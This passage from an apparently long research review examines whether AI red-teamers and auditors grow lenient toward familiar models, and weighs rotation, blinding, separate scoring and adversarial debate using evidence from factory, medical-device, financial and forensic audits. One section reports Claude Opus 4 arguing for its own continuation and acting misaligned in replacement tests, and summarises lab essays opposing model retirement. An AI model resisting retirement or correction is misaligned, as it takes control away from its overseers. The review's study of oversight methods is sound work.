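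Familiarity could narrow the testing even without such pressure. One participant, a university researcher, said that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training method, and become less creative. Their results would look much like those of testers who had grown fond of the model and eased off, since both groups would find fewer new faults over time. Asking testers how they feel about the model might help to separate the two explanations.

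Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 members of the public in South Korea, all students or graduates of regional universities. Many Koreans stereotype this group as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot repeat that stereotype, then gave interviews. Each could pick the model they knew best, and most chose ChatGPT. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Their distress rose over the session (Cohen's *d* = 1.08, a large effect).

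Participants came closest to expressing warmth towards the model when their attacks failed. Many felt relieved as well as frustrated, and some found the model's refusal to insult them moving. One said that she agreed more with the AI's answers when her attack had failed. A red-teamer who is glad to see a model behave well has a reason to stop testing, but these participants don't seem to have wanted to, since 14 of the 20 said the session was too short.

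The model's manner made some of their judgments harsher rather than more lenient. Many rated an answer as more harmful when its tone was realistic and human-like. This makes sense when the model is insulting someone, because a human-like insult hurts more than a mechanical one. The same reasoning may not apply when a human-like model gets a date wrong.

Participants judged other answers leniently for reasons that had little to do with liking. When the chatbot backed up a stereotype with statistics or a systematic argument, many set aside their discomfort and classed the answer as safe, because they found it hard to argue with something that seemed intelligent and well informed. They also marked some harmful answers as ambiguous because they thought their own prompt had asked for the stereotype too directly. That may have been fair, but a red-teamer who blames the prompt too readily will report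 fewer faults, whatever they feel about the model. With 20 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how common either habit is among professionals.

Other research on red-teamers concentrates on their mental health. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who label, moderate or test content and interviewed 22, seven of whom did some red-teaming. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, collect earlier research and press accounts in which red-teamers report guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep. To find out whether a model will help a violent extremist, a tester may have to write like one for hours. Some testers felt worse about themselves as they got better at it. However, people in a red-teaming study by Anthropic felt positively about their tasks.

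Guilt could make a tester ease off as much as affection could. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people had to give a virtual learner electric shocks when she answered questions wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Participants who communicated with her only by text also showed some stress, but less. This fits reluctance to hurt, one of the routes to leniency described earlier. But as with the robots that begged to stay on, discomfort doesn't prove that people would have acted differently. A red-teamer may also feel bad about the role they are playing without feeling anything for the model.

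Attachment to the model hardly appears in this research. The strain that red-teamers describe comes mostly from harmful content and from playing the attacker. This is some evidence that attachment isn't a prominent part of the job, but the interviewers were asking about other things. Even if Ren and colleagues had asked all 17 participants whether they had grown attached to a model, and all had said no, about 16% of red-teamers could still have done so. At that rate, a random sample of 17 would include no attached red-teamers about one time in 20 (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05). Their sample also wasn't random, and most of the participants were new to the work.

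### Researchers who object to retiring models

Some people who work closely with models argue openly on the models' behalf. Anima Labs, a research lab founded by Antra Tessera and a researcher known as Janus, objects to *deprecation*, the withdrawal of an older model from service. Fiora Starlight sets out the case in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the lab that she published in November 2026, before the founders had reviewed it. She writes that retiring models is disrespectful because many of them, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to it, and that it is also a problem for the alignment of future models.

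In *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025, revised April 2026), the founders argue that retirement is at least partly irreversible and that developers shouldn't retire models while so much about them remains uncertain. They say keeping a copy doesn't fully solve this because it doesn't preserve the working relationships and communities that formed around the model. They also argue that cooperating with models produces better ways of finding out what the models prefer, while training a model not to express a wish to continue makes that wish harder to detect. If they are right, a tester on good terms with a model could learn things that a more distant or hostile tester would miss.

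This is plausible. Police interviewers build rapport for a similar reason, although there is no good evidence that it works on a model (see the previous section). Anthropic's findings also support the lab's main observation, even though the company has a commercial reason to play it down. Anthropic has reported that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and behaved in misaligned ways when it had no ethical means of avoiding replacement. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models has downsides for users and research, and possible risks for safety and the models' own welfare. It still retires them because keeping them available is expensive and complicated, but it has committed to preserving their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and interviewing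 them before retirement.

The Cipher Brief's *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) rejects the idea of model welfare entirely, arguing that AI systems do not feel or suffer and that developers must not train them to act as though they do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), is more sympathetic to Anthropic's commitments but thinks some of the requests people make on models' behalf go too far. A critic could also suspect that people who are close to the models have come to identify with them.

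One part of Starlight's essay gives that suspicion some support. According to the lab's data, newer models are much less averse to retirement than older ones. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer in ways that damage them. She therefore treats an old model's aversion as a reason against retirement and a new model's calm as a possible sign of harm. If both results support the same conclusion, the data are a weak test of it. She could still be right, since a model could learn to hide an aversion. To check, researchers would need to say in advance how a model that really was at ease with retirement would behave differently from one that had learned to appear so.

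The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at who is closer to the models. People may object to retiring models because they have grown attached to them, or they may have chosen to work closely with models because they already thought models mattered. Anima Labs' researchers aren't auditing these models for a developer, so their essays are advocacy rather than audits made too lenient by attachment. A fairer test of their method would be whether they find both faults and virtues that more distant testers miss.

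### No direct measurements of professionals

No published study seems to have measured leniency in professional red-teamers or auditors. The closest evidence is a few striking cases, one company's account of its own mistake, and interviews about other subjects.

Limited access is one reason such reports are scarce. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, observe that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams, and that companies have little incentive to disclose how the teams work. Confidentiality agreements can also stop testers from describing what they found. A red-teamer might have to reveal an unfixed fault to admit going easy on a model.

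Developers could learn something from records they may already have. When a fault comes to light after release, a developer could go back through its red-teamers' conversations with the model and sort the miss into one of three kinds:

- Nobody tried anything that would have exposed the fault.
- A tester triggered the fault but didn't report it.
- A tester reported the fault but graded it as minor.

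Reduced checking would produce more misses of the first kind, reluctance to hurt would produce more of the second, and a halo effect would produce more of the third. To connect any of them with liking, the developer would also need to have asked testers how they felt about the model before anyone knew about the fault, since people may change their opinion of a model that has just embarrassed them. Even then, the developer would have to account for managers who wanted a short list.

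Researchers could look for this bias in auditors by comparing their interview notes and early drafts with the final report, though outsiders rarely see the drafts. If the verdict became milder, the auditors may have softened it because they liked the developer's staff, because they wanted to keep their access, or because they were correcting an early mistake.

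## Rotation: evidence from inspectors and financial auditors

If overseers grow lenient as they get to know a model, a developer could try *rotation*, which means replacing whoever judges a given model or site after a set period or number of contacts. Studies of rotation in AI testing are hard to find, but researchers have compared the reports of factory inspectors and financial auditors who were familiar with a site or company with the reports of those who were not. Inspectors and financial auditors judge firms and get to know the managers, so they resemble AI auditors more than they resemble red-teamers, and they have little in common with people who rate anonymous answers.

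### Factory auditors who return

Brands that buy from overseas factories often pay for audits that look for child labour, illegal working hours and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before (p = .03), which would lower the average of 6.5 violations per audit to about 6.2.

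Factories also fix problems between audits, which would make accurate returning auditors look lenient. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. Auditors found 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Without the adjustment, the small effect of a familiar auditor would have been mixed with this much larger decline. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so a factory's record probably didn't decide who went back.

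Who paid for the audit had a bigger effect than whether the auditor knew the site. Auditors found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid instead of the buyer. Each extra course taken by a team's best-trained member added about 0.14 violations, so two courses would roughly offset the reduction from having a familiar auditor. Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though the gain tapered off.

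The study can't show why returning auditors recorded fewer violations. They may have become friendly with the managers, looked again at the problems they found last time, or taken bribes. The study also had no independent count of violations, so some of the missing 4% could be trivial points that a better-informed auditor rightly left out. A good relationship may also have benefits that a count of violations doesn't measure. In separate research on a large auditing company's records, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when monitoring signalled a cooperative approach, especially if the auditors were highly trained.

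### Inspectors at medical-device plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants that make medical devices, and later recalls provide a rough check on its inspectors' verdicts. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, found that verdicts generally predicted recalls, but less reliably with each repeat visit by the same inspector. Recalls occurred at a 21% higher rate after an inspector's second visit to a plant than after the first, and at a 57% higher rate after the third visit than after the first. The 57% figure is less certain because the data include only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

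The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows no detectable change in how often inspectors chose "official action", the harshest outcome, when they were already familiar with a plant. They gave about as many harsh verdicts but were less accurate about which plants should get them. In signal-detection terms, this looks more like weaker discrimination than a higher threshold. Checking less, or checking the same places each time, would produce this pattern. The inspectors could still have been somewhat lenient, because an unchanged rate of harsh verdicts would be too low if the plants they revisited were in worse condition.

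General fatigue is a poor explanation, because an inspector's experience at other plants did not raise the recall hazard. The pattern also held when Ball and colleagues compared each inspector's own inspections with one another. Recent recalls and previous verdicts didn't detectably predict repeat visits, though plants whose devices needed the strictest kind of approval had more repeat visits. The analysis adjusts for that difference, but the FDA may have had other reasons for sending an inspector back.

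The order of visits seems to matter as much as their number. In 73% of repeat visits, the inspector had also made the plant's previous inspection. Each of these returns was associated with a recall hazard about 22% higher, while each return after a different inspector's visit was associated with a hazard about 40% lower. Perhaps the other inspector caught what the first had missed, or the first took more care because a colleague had just seen the plant. The 40% figure comes from only 423 visits, and it is so large that these plants may also have differed in some other way. Still, it gives some reason to think that it is worth bringing back an inspector who knows the plant, provided that a different inspector visits in between.

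*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), from INFORMS, which published the study, estimates that rotating inspectors would lead to 100 fewer recalls a year, a 20% reduction. That estimate assumes that repeat visits by the same inspector caused the extra recalls. Shah, quoted in Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), suggested both "overly familiar relationships" and "unwanted complacency" as causes, and only the first involves liking.

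### Auditors who like the client

Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Riley (2012) point out in *The Interplay of Interpersonal Affect and Source Reliability on Auditors' Inventory Judgments* that researchers have mostly studied how auditors respond to a client's competence, objectivity and integrity. A few researchers have run experiments on likeability instead. In *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments*, Schafer and Schafer (2019) studied whether a manager's likeability affects auditors' estimates of fraud risk when likeability is unrelated to that risk. They concluded that better training could help auditors separate relevant cues from irrelevant ones.

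Another experiment suggests that one auditor's liking for a client can influence a second auditor who never meets the client. *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (Salisbury, 2015) describes how 119 managers at two Big Four accounting firms reviewed a fictional colleague's work on a company's inventory. Some read that the colleague had found the company's controller, who runs its accounts, "extremely pleasant" and had recommended no write-down of the inventory's value. Others read that the controller was arrogant and condescending, and that the colleague had recommended a $1.2 million write-down. A control group read no remarks about the controller's personality.

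Reviewers who read that the controller was pleasant favoured lower write-downs, and those who read that the controller was unpleasant favoured much higher ones. The remarks always matched the recommendation, so only the comparison with the control group can isolate their effect. Salisbury reports the direction of that effect but not its size. The managers had nine years' experience on average. The researchers' explanation is that trying to ignore a remark can make it more prominent in memory. If so, telling reviewers to disregard it would be a poor remedy.

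### Replacing the audit partner

Accounting firms put one partner in charge of each company's audit, and many countries limit how long that partner can stay. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. ACCA (2018), an accountancy body, reports how often auditors made such corrections:

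| Stage of the partner's term | Audits with corrections |
|---|---|
| Final year before compulsory rotation | 77% |
| New partner's first year | 75% |
| Years unaffected by rotation | 66% |

Nearly twice as many corrections lowered profits as raised them, and those that lowered profits did so by 16.2% on average. The new partner's result could come from a fresh look or from having no ties to the client. Neither explains the result for departing partners, who had known the client longest and should have been the most lenient. They presumably expected a successor to read their files, so much of the benefit of rotation may come from knowing that a colleague will soon see the work, which can make judges stricter even with people they know well. Zhang suggested to ACCA that long relationships in China may encourage collusion, which is a different problem from liking.

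American studies have found much less. US law limits lead partners to five years with a client, and *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found no evidence that audit quality fell over that time and little sign that a new partner improved it. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes a second study, co-written by Robert Whited of North Carolina State University, that found no improvement in the first year or two and some evidence of a decline under new partners, perhaps because they knew less about the client.

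These null results don't show that familiarity is harmless. A new partner's lack of knowledge could offset the benefit of a fresh view, and a five-year limit may end most relationships before they do much damage. The US studies also assessed the quality of audits and financial reporting, while the Chinese records show the actual corrections, which are closer to an auditor's own decisions.

Rotation is disruptive whether or not it helps. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours rose after a compulsory change of partner while fees fell, and that both trends later reversed. Audit firms prepared for the change by having the next partner "shadow" the audit. An earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found that changing the whole audit firm or replacing a partner early was more disruptive than a scheduled change of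 partner. But companies may change audit firms because something has gone wrong, so this isn't a fair test of compulsory firm rotation.

### What incentives did in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The audits were unreliable despite this rotation. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, often paying less than it cost to take the readings.

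For two years, the researchers ran a different audit system at about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. To measure accuracy under the old system, they had engineers repeat readings at some of the other plants.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

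Liking probably had little to do with the original problem. Auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and some seem not to have taken all the readings. However, random assignment also broke up any existing relationships, and Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fee and the repeat readings. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

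The experiment suggests that rotating AI auditors is no substitute for making them independent. If a developer can choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire it, a new auditor every three years will have the same incentive to please the developer as the last one. A regulator or an industry fund could instead assign and pay auditors, and have someone repeat a random share of their tests.

### Finding out whether liking is the cause

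Suppose that a developer regularly plants known faults in a model, and that a red-teamer finds fewer of them after ten weeks. Planting the faults rules out the possibility that the model has simply improved. The developer could then change one thing at a time:

- If the red-teamer is tired, a week away from testing should help, even if they return to the same model.
- If their methods have become routine, an unfamiliar set of attacks should help.
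- If managers are discouraging long lists of faults, a bonus for each confirmed fault should help.
- If they like the model, they should do better when the same faults appear in a version with a plainer manner.

The last test would need a comparison with newcomers, because the plainer version might make faults easier for everyone to see. Rotation might help in the first two cases as well as the last, so a developer could use it without knowing the cause. But a rest or a new list of attacks would be cheaper than bringing in a new red-teamer.

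### Models, versions and length of contact

Moving a red-teamer to the next version of the same model would preserve most of their knowledge, but probably most of their liking too, since versions often share a name and a similar style. Moving them to a different family of models would interrupt the relationship more, but would also waste more of their knowledge. The FDA results suggest a compromise in which two red-teamers swap models and later swap back, so that each returns after someone else has tested the model.

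None of these studies shows how long a red-teamer should stay. The limits in other fields are three years for Gujarat's audit firms, five for American audit partners and six for companies that verify greenhouse gas reports in California. Those auditors may see a client for a few days or weeks a year, while a red-teamer can talk to a model all day, so hours of contact would be a better unit than years. The month-long chatbot trials described earlier involved too few hours to show what the limit should be.

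A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. All of its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that an experienced red-teamer with no bias misses 20% of a model's faults. A newcomer misses another 20 percentage points in the first week, and this extra amount halves every week as they learn. Familiarity then adds *g* points for each week after the first. In week *t*,

miss rate = 20 + 20 × 0.5^(t − 1) + g × (t − 1)

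The table gives the average miss rate over a whole stay, after which another newcomer takes over.

| Length of stay | g = 0 | g = 0.25 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| 8 weeks | 25.0% | 25.9% | 28.5% |
| 26 weeks | 21.5% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| 52 weeks | 20.8% | 27.1% | 46.3% |

If familiarity does no harm, rotation only adds learning periods. If it raises the miss rate by a quarter of a point a week, the best stay is about 18 weeks, and at one point a week it is about nine. A month is too short in every column. The factory study gives a rough idea of which rate is more realistic. If a red-teamer who finds 80% of faults began to find 4% fewer, the miss rate would rise by about three points, which would take about 13 weeks at a quarter of a point a week. But nobody knows how a return visit to a factory compares with a week of conversation.

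The calculation leaves out one advantage of rotation, which is that different people tend to find different faults. A newcomer may catch something that their predecessor would have missed even at their strictest. New faults found after a handover therefore don't prove that the previous red-teamer had become lenient.

### What to hand over

A good handover shortens the learning period. In the example where familiarity adds one point a week, a handover that halved the newcomer's extra misses would cut the best stay from nine weeks to six and the average miss rate from 28.4% to 25.8%. The notes should probably include the exact prompts, the model's replies, the attacks that failed and any unfixed faults. They should leave out remarks such as "a pleasure to work with", since the inventory experiment suggests that a reader may pick up the attitude they express.

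Shadowing is riskier because the newcomer hears the predecessor's opinions along with the facts. A developer could have the newcomer test the model alone for a few days before reading the predecessor's notes. This would take some time, but any faults the newcomer found that weren't in the notes would show where to look next.

AI auditors also need to know the developer's staff and systems, which take longer to learn than a model's habits. The multi-year role that Brundage and colleagues propose for lead auditors would preserve that knowledge. A fixed end date and a named successor might keep the lead auditor strict, as they seem to have done for departing audit partners in China. Raters have the least need for rotation, because a company can randomly assign them anonymous answers from many models so that no rater spends long with any one model.

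## Blinding, separate judging and adversarial pairing

Instead of rotating the people who judge a model, a developer could keep the same people and change what they see or what job they do. *Blinding* hides information that could bias a judge, such as the model's name or manner. In *separate judging*, one person questions the model and another scores the result. *Adversarial pairing* assigns two people to the same case, one to find fault and one to defend.

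### Hiding the model's name

The simplest blinding is to remove the model's name, label the answers "A" and "B", and shuffle their order. A rater then can't favour a model because of its reputation or because they use it at home. Arena hides names until after the vote, but Chen and colleagues found that votes there still correlate with tone, because the tone remains in the text.

Style can also reveal which model wrote an answer. A red-teamer who has spent months with a model would probably recognise phrases it often uses. To check for this, a developer could wait until scorers have handed in all their scores, then ask them to guess which model wrote each answer. With four models in the test, scorers who can't tell them apart should guess right about 25% of the time. If they guess right 60% of the time, removing the names has done very little to blind them.

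### Rewriting answers in one neutral style

Blinding a scorer to manner takes more work:

1. An editor, who could be a person or a language model, removes greetings, praise, emojis and offers of further help, and puts every answer into the same plain format.
2. The editor keeps every claim, number, caveat and mistake.
3. A second editor lists the claims in both versions and compares the lists.
4. A scorer who hasn't seen the originals grades the rewritten answers.

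The friendly refund answer from earlier would become "60 days". The third step is needed because a language model may correct the answer to 61 days while tidying it, which would hide the error from the scorer. The developer can estimate how often this happens by adding answers with known errors and counting how many errors remain.

Some wording is harder to classify. A model that writes "I think it's 60" is warning the user that the answer may be wrong, so an editor who cuts "I think" makes the model look more confident than it was. The editor should also keep "You're right, it's 60" when the model is agreeing with a user's mistake, because that is sycophancy rather than warmth.

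Neutral rewriting doesn't work when evaluators are testing a model's manner. A scorer who reads only the neutral version can't tell whether a chatbot pleads with users to stay or encourages them to depend on it. Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) tested a method for making a chatbot's replies fit the user's feelings better in *EmoStance*. Twenty annotators made 800 comparisons without knowing which system had written which reply, and the new method won 62.2% of those with a clear winner. Hiding the system's identity made sense, but a neutral rewrite would have removed the differences the annotators were judging.

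A developer who cares about both accuracy and manner therefore needs two groups of scorers, one for the plain rewrites and one for the original answers. If both groups grade accuracy, the average gap between their scores estimates how much more leniently scorers treat the originals than the plain rewrites.

### Medical evidence on blinding

The best evidence on blinding comes from medical trials, in which assessors decide, for example, whether a wound has healed. An assessor who knows which patients got the new treatment may hope that it worked. Hope and liking are different, but either could lead someone to judge more favourably.

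Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged essentially the same patients (*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*). The table shows how many treatment failures each kind of assessor recorded.

| Patients | Blinded assessors | Unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
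| Control group | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of the new treatment by 36%, measured by the odds of failure (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). They also recorded fewer failures in the control group, which is hard to explain by hope for the new treatment. In some trials they used a different method from the blinded assessors, such as examining a wound directly instead of looking at a photograph. The difference between the two rows is therefore better evidence of bias than either row alone.

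Blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. Changing the verdict on a median of only 3% of patients would have removed the gap between the blinded and unblinded estimates of a treatment's effect. A developer who checks only that two scorers usually agree could easily miss this kind of bias.

A larger study by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, known as the MetaBLIND study, compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't, and found no clear difference. In 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio between the two sets of results was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and a lower number means that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. Results for blinding patients and healthcare staff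 were similar. The researchers were surprised by these findings.

In the first study, both kinds of assessor judged the same patients, so they differed mainly in whether they knew the treatment. MetaBLIND compared different trials, and Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the unblinded ones may have taken a wider range of patients and controlled their treatment less strictly. The treatment would then have worked less well in those trials, which could have hidden exaggeration by the assessors. The first study relied on trials with both kinds of assessor, but these are rare, and their researchers may have expected bias.

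The estimates are also closer than they look. On the same scale, the first study's interval is 0.43 to 0.96, which overlaps with MetaBLIND's, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would be compatible with both. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of 47 studies, found signs of exaggeration in comparisons both within and between trials, though it rates the within-trial evidence as moderately certain and the between-trial evidence as less certain. Another between-trial study, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, agrees with MetaBLIND. It compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for assessors' reports of harm, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.07.

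For a developer, the first kind of study is the closer parallel, because two people can score the same transcript with and without the model's manner. It suggests that blinding is worth having, though the average benefit is probably smaller than 36%. Blinding should help most where scorers have to use judgment. In the first study, the exaggeration was 45% for clearly subjective outcomes and 7% for moderately subjective ones, although this difference could be due to chance. Rating how serious a fault is resembles the clearly subjective outcomes, while checking whether 60 is the right number of days is more objective than either kind.

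### One person asks, another scores

A red-teamer has to read each reply to choose the next attack, and a change in the model's tone may be the first sign that an attack is working. If a program rewrote the replies during the conversation, the red-teamer would lose those signs. A scorer who reads the transcript afterwards doesn't need them, so a developer can blind a separate scorer by rewriting the transcript, while the red-teamer still sees the original replies.

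Some medical trials have worked similarly. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) covers trials that used rating scales, such as scores for facial wrinkles. In six of the 16 trials in the main analysis, blinded assessors scored photographs, video or other images, while an unblinded clinician examined the patient in person. In four of those six, that clinician had also treated the patient. Across all 16 trials, the unblinded scores made the treatments look 68% more effective, with a wide confidence interval of 14% to 230%. The review can't separate the effect of knowing the treatment from the effect of having met the patient, or of looking at a face instead of a photograph. A developer who separates the two jobs changes all of these at once, so the combined effect is what matters in practice.

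The written rubric can itself introduce bias. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of attack prompts. They argue that what counts as harm depends on choices about prompts, categories and measures, which people rarely write down. A red-teamer who drafted the rubric after weeks with a model could leave out faults they had learned to forgive, so someone else should write it before testing starts.

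The scorer should also get the whole conversation, because some of the risks these practitioners described build up over many turns, and because a red-teamer who picks the extracts has already done part of the judging. Covering notes are also a risk, as the inventory experiment suggested.

Separate judging has two main weaknesses. A scorer can't make up for questions that the red-teamer never asked. The scorer also lacks context, and may take a joke for a threat or fail to see that an odd reply was a breakthrough. To supply some of that context, the red-teamer could answer written questions about what a prompt was meant to do, without giving an opinion on the reply.

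Auditors could divide their work in the same way. One would interview the developer's engineers, and another would read the interview notes, with names and personal remarks removed, and decide whether the company meets the standard. The second auditor would not see the engineers' hesitations and evasions, so the notes would have to record them as plainly as possible ("did not answer when asked twice").

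### Experts who take a side

In adversarial pairing, one tester looks for faults, another argues that the faults are minor or that the test was unfair, and a third person weighs the two cases. Only the third person has to be neutral. A tester who likes the model still has a reason to attack it if that is their assigned job. Courts in some countries work on a similar principle, and research on their expert witnesses shows how it can go wrong.

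For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how likely sexual offenders were to offend again. The experts first attended a two-day workshop on the tests they would use, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Weeks later they returned, met a real lawyer, and each scored the same four case files, which they believed were part of a large batch. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

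Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had, though not every expert showed the bias. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, if scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

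Researchers call this *adversarial allegiance*. Studies of real cases had found the same pattern, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that such studies can't show the reason for it, because lawyers might simply hire experts who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that the experiment rules this out because it assigned the sides at random. If a developer lets testers volunteer to attack or defend a model, the testers will probably choose the side they already favor, and being on that side will probably bias them too. Drawing lots would remove only the first effect.

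Pairing can therefore replace one bias with another. A tester who was too kind to a model may become too harsh after a day of arguing against it, and the tester defending it may become even kinder. Neither person's score should be treated as final. A rubric may limit the problem, since the experts' bias was clearer on a test of psychopathic traits that relies more on judgment than on a more standardised test.

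Other ways of correcting for allegiance have worked poorly. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people trained in legal psychology the file of an ambiguous child abuse case. Each worked for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. About half used a structured method in which they listed the evidence, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it.

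The side people were on affected which evidence they called most compelling. On a scale from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim), the two sides differed by 0.19, and the structured method did not detectably reduce this difference. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility leaned the same way, averaging about 27 out of 100 on the alleged victim's side and 20 on the defence's, but the difference was not significant. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier experiments in which telling people to consider both sides, or giving them alternative scenarios, had little or no effect.

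If AI testers behave similarly, comparing only their final grades could miss a bias in what they choose to report. The brief they receive may also matter. The defence's letter presented only doubts about the allegation, and people who received it rated the case as less difficult than those who received the court's balanced letter (about 35 versus 48 on a 100-point scale). Both testers in a pair should probably get the same neutral description of the model, and only their tasks should differ.

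### Can a third person decide well?

Adversarial pairing depends on the judge who hears both sides. Researchers have studied such judges with AI systems as the advocates, because *debate* is a proposed way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The judges were mostly non-experts deciding questions of fact, and none was grading a model's faults.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements on an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns for each side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser answered each person's questions and argued for one statement, which was correct in some sessions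 and wrong in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gain from debate is less impressive because the people who read debates started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Even if the debate had only confused them into choosing at random, their accuracy would have risen to 50%. The group with a single adviser started above 50%, so it could not have improved this way. Combining several judges' answers by weighted vote gave a better result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Language models were less reliable judges. Debate made some more accurate and others less accurate, so a developer can't assume that an AI judge would do as well as a person.

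Other studies suggest that the main benefit is protection from a persuasive but wrong adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream beliefs, 8.6% switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after consulting a single AI adviser. Earlier research described in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that judges agreed more with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. An enthusiastic tester who reports alone on a favourite model is in a similar position to a single AI adviser.

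The quality of the advocates matters too. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were right 84% of the time when two people argued opposite sides and 74% when one person argued for a single answer. With AI advocates, the figures were 78% for two and 80% for one. Those were 2023 models, which quoted the evidence much less than the human advocates did. Pairing could also fail to help if the defender is half-hearted or the fault-finder doesn't know the model well.

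Style can also sway the judge of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most debates, one side's arguments used a manipulative style, such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic, while the other side's stayed the same. The manipulative style moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers gave the style to the true accusation in half of these debates and to the false one in the rest, so which side was right can't explain the effect.

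The result may overstate the usual effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. None of the four styles, which did not include warmth, had a significant effect when tested alone. Still, a third person who hears a charming defender and a dry prosecutor may have the same difficulty as a rater comparing two answers. Both sides could submit short written arguments of equal length, and an editor could rewrite them in the same plain style.

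### What official guidance covers

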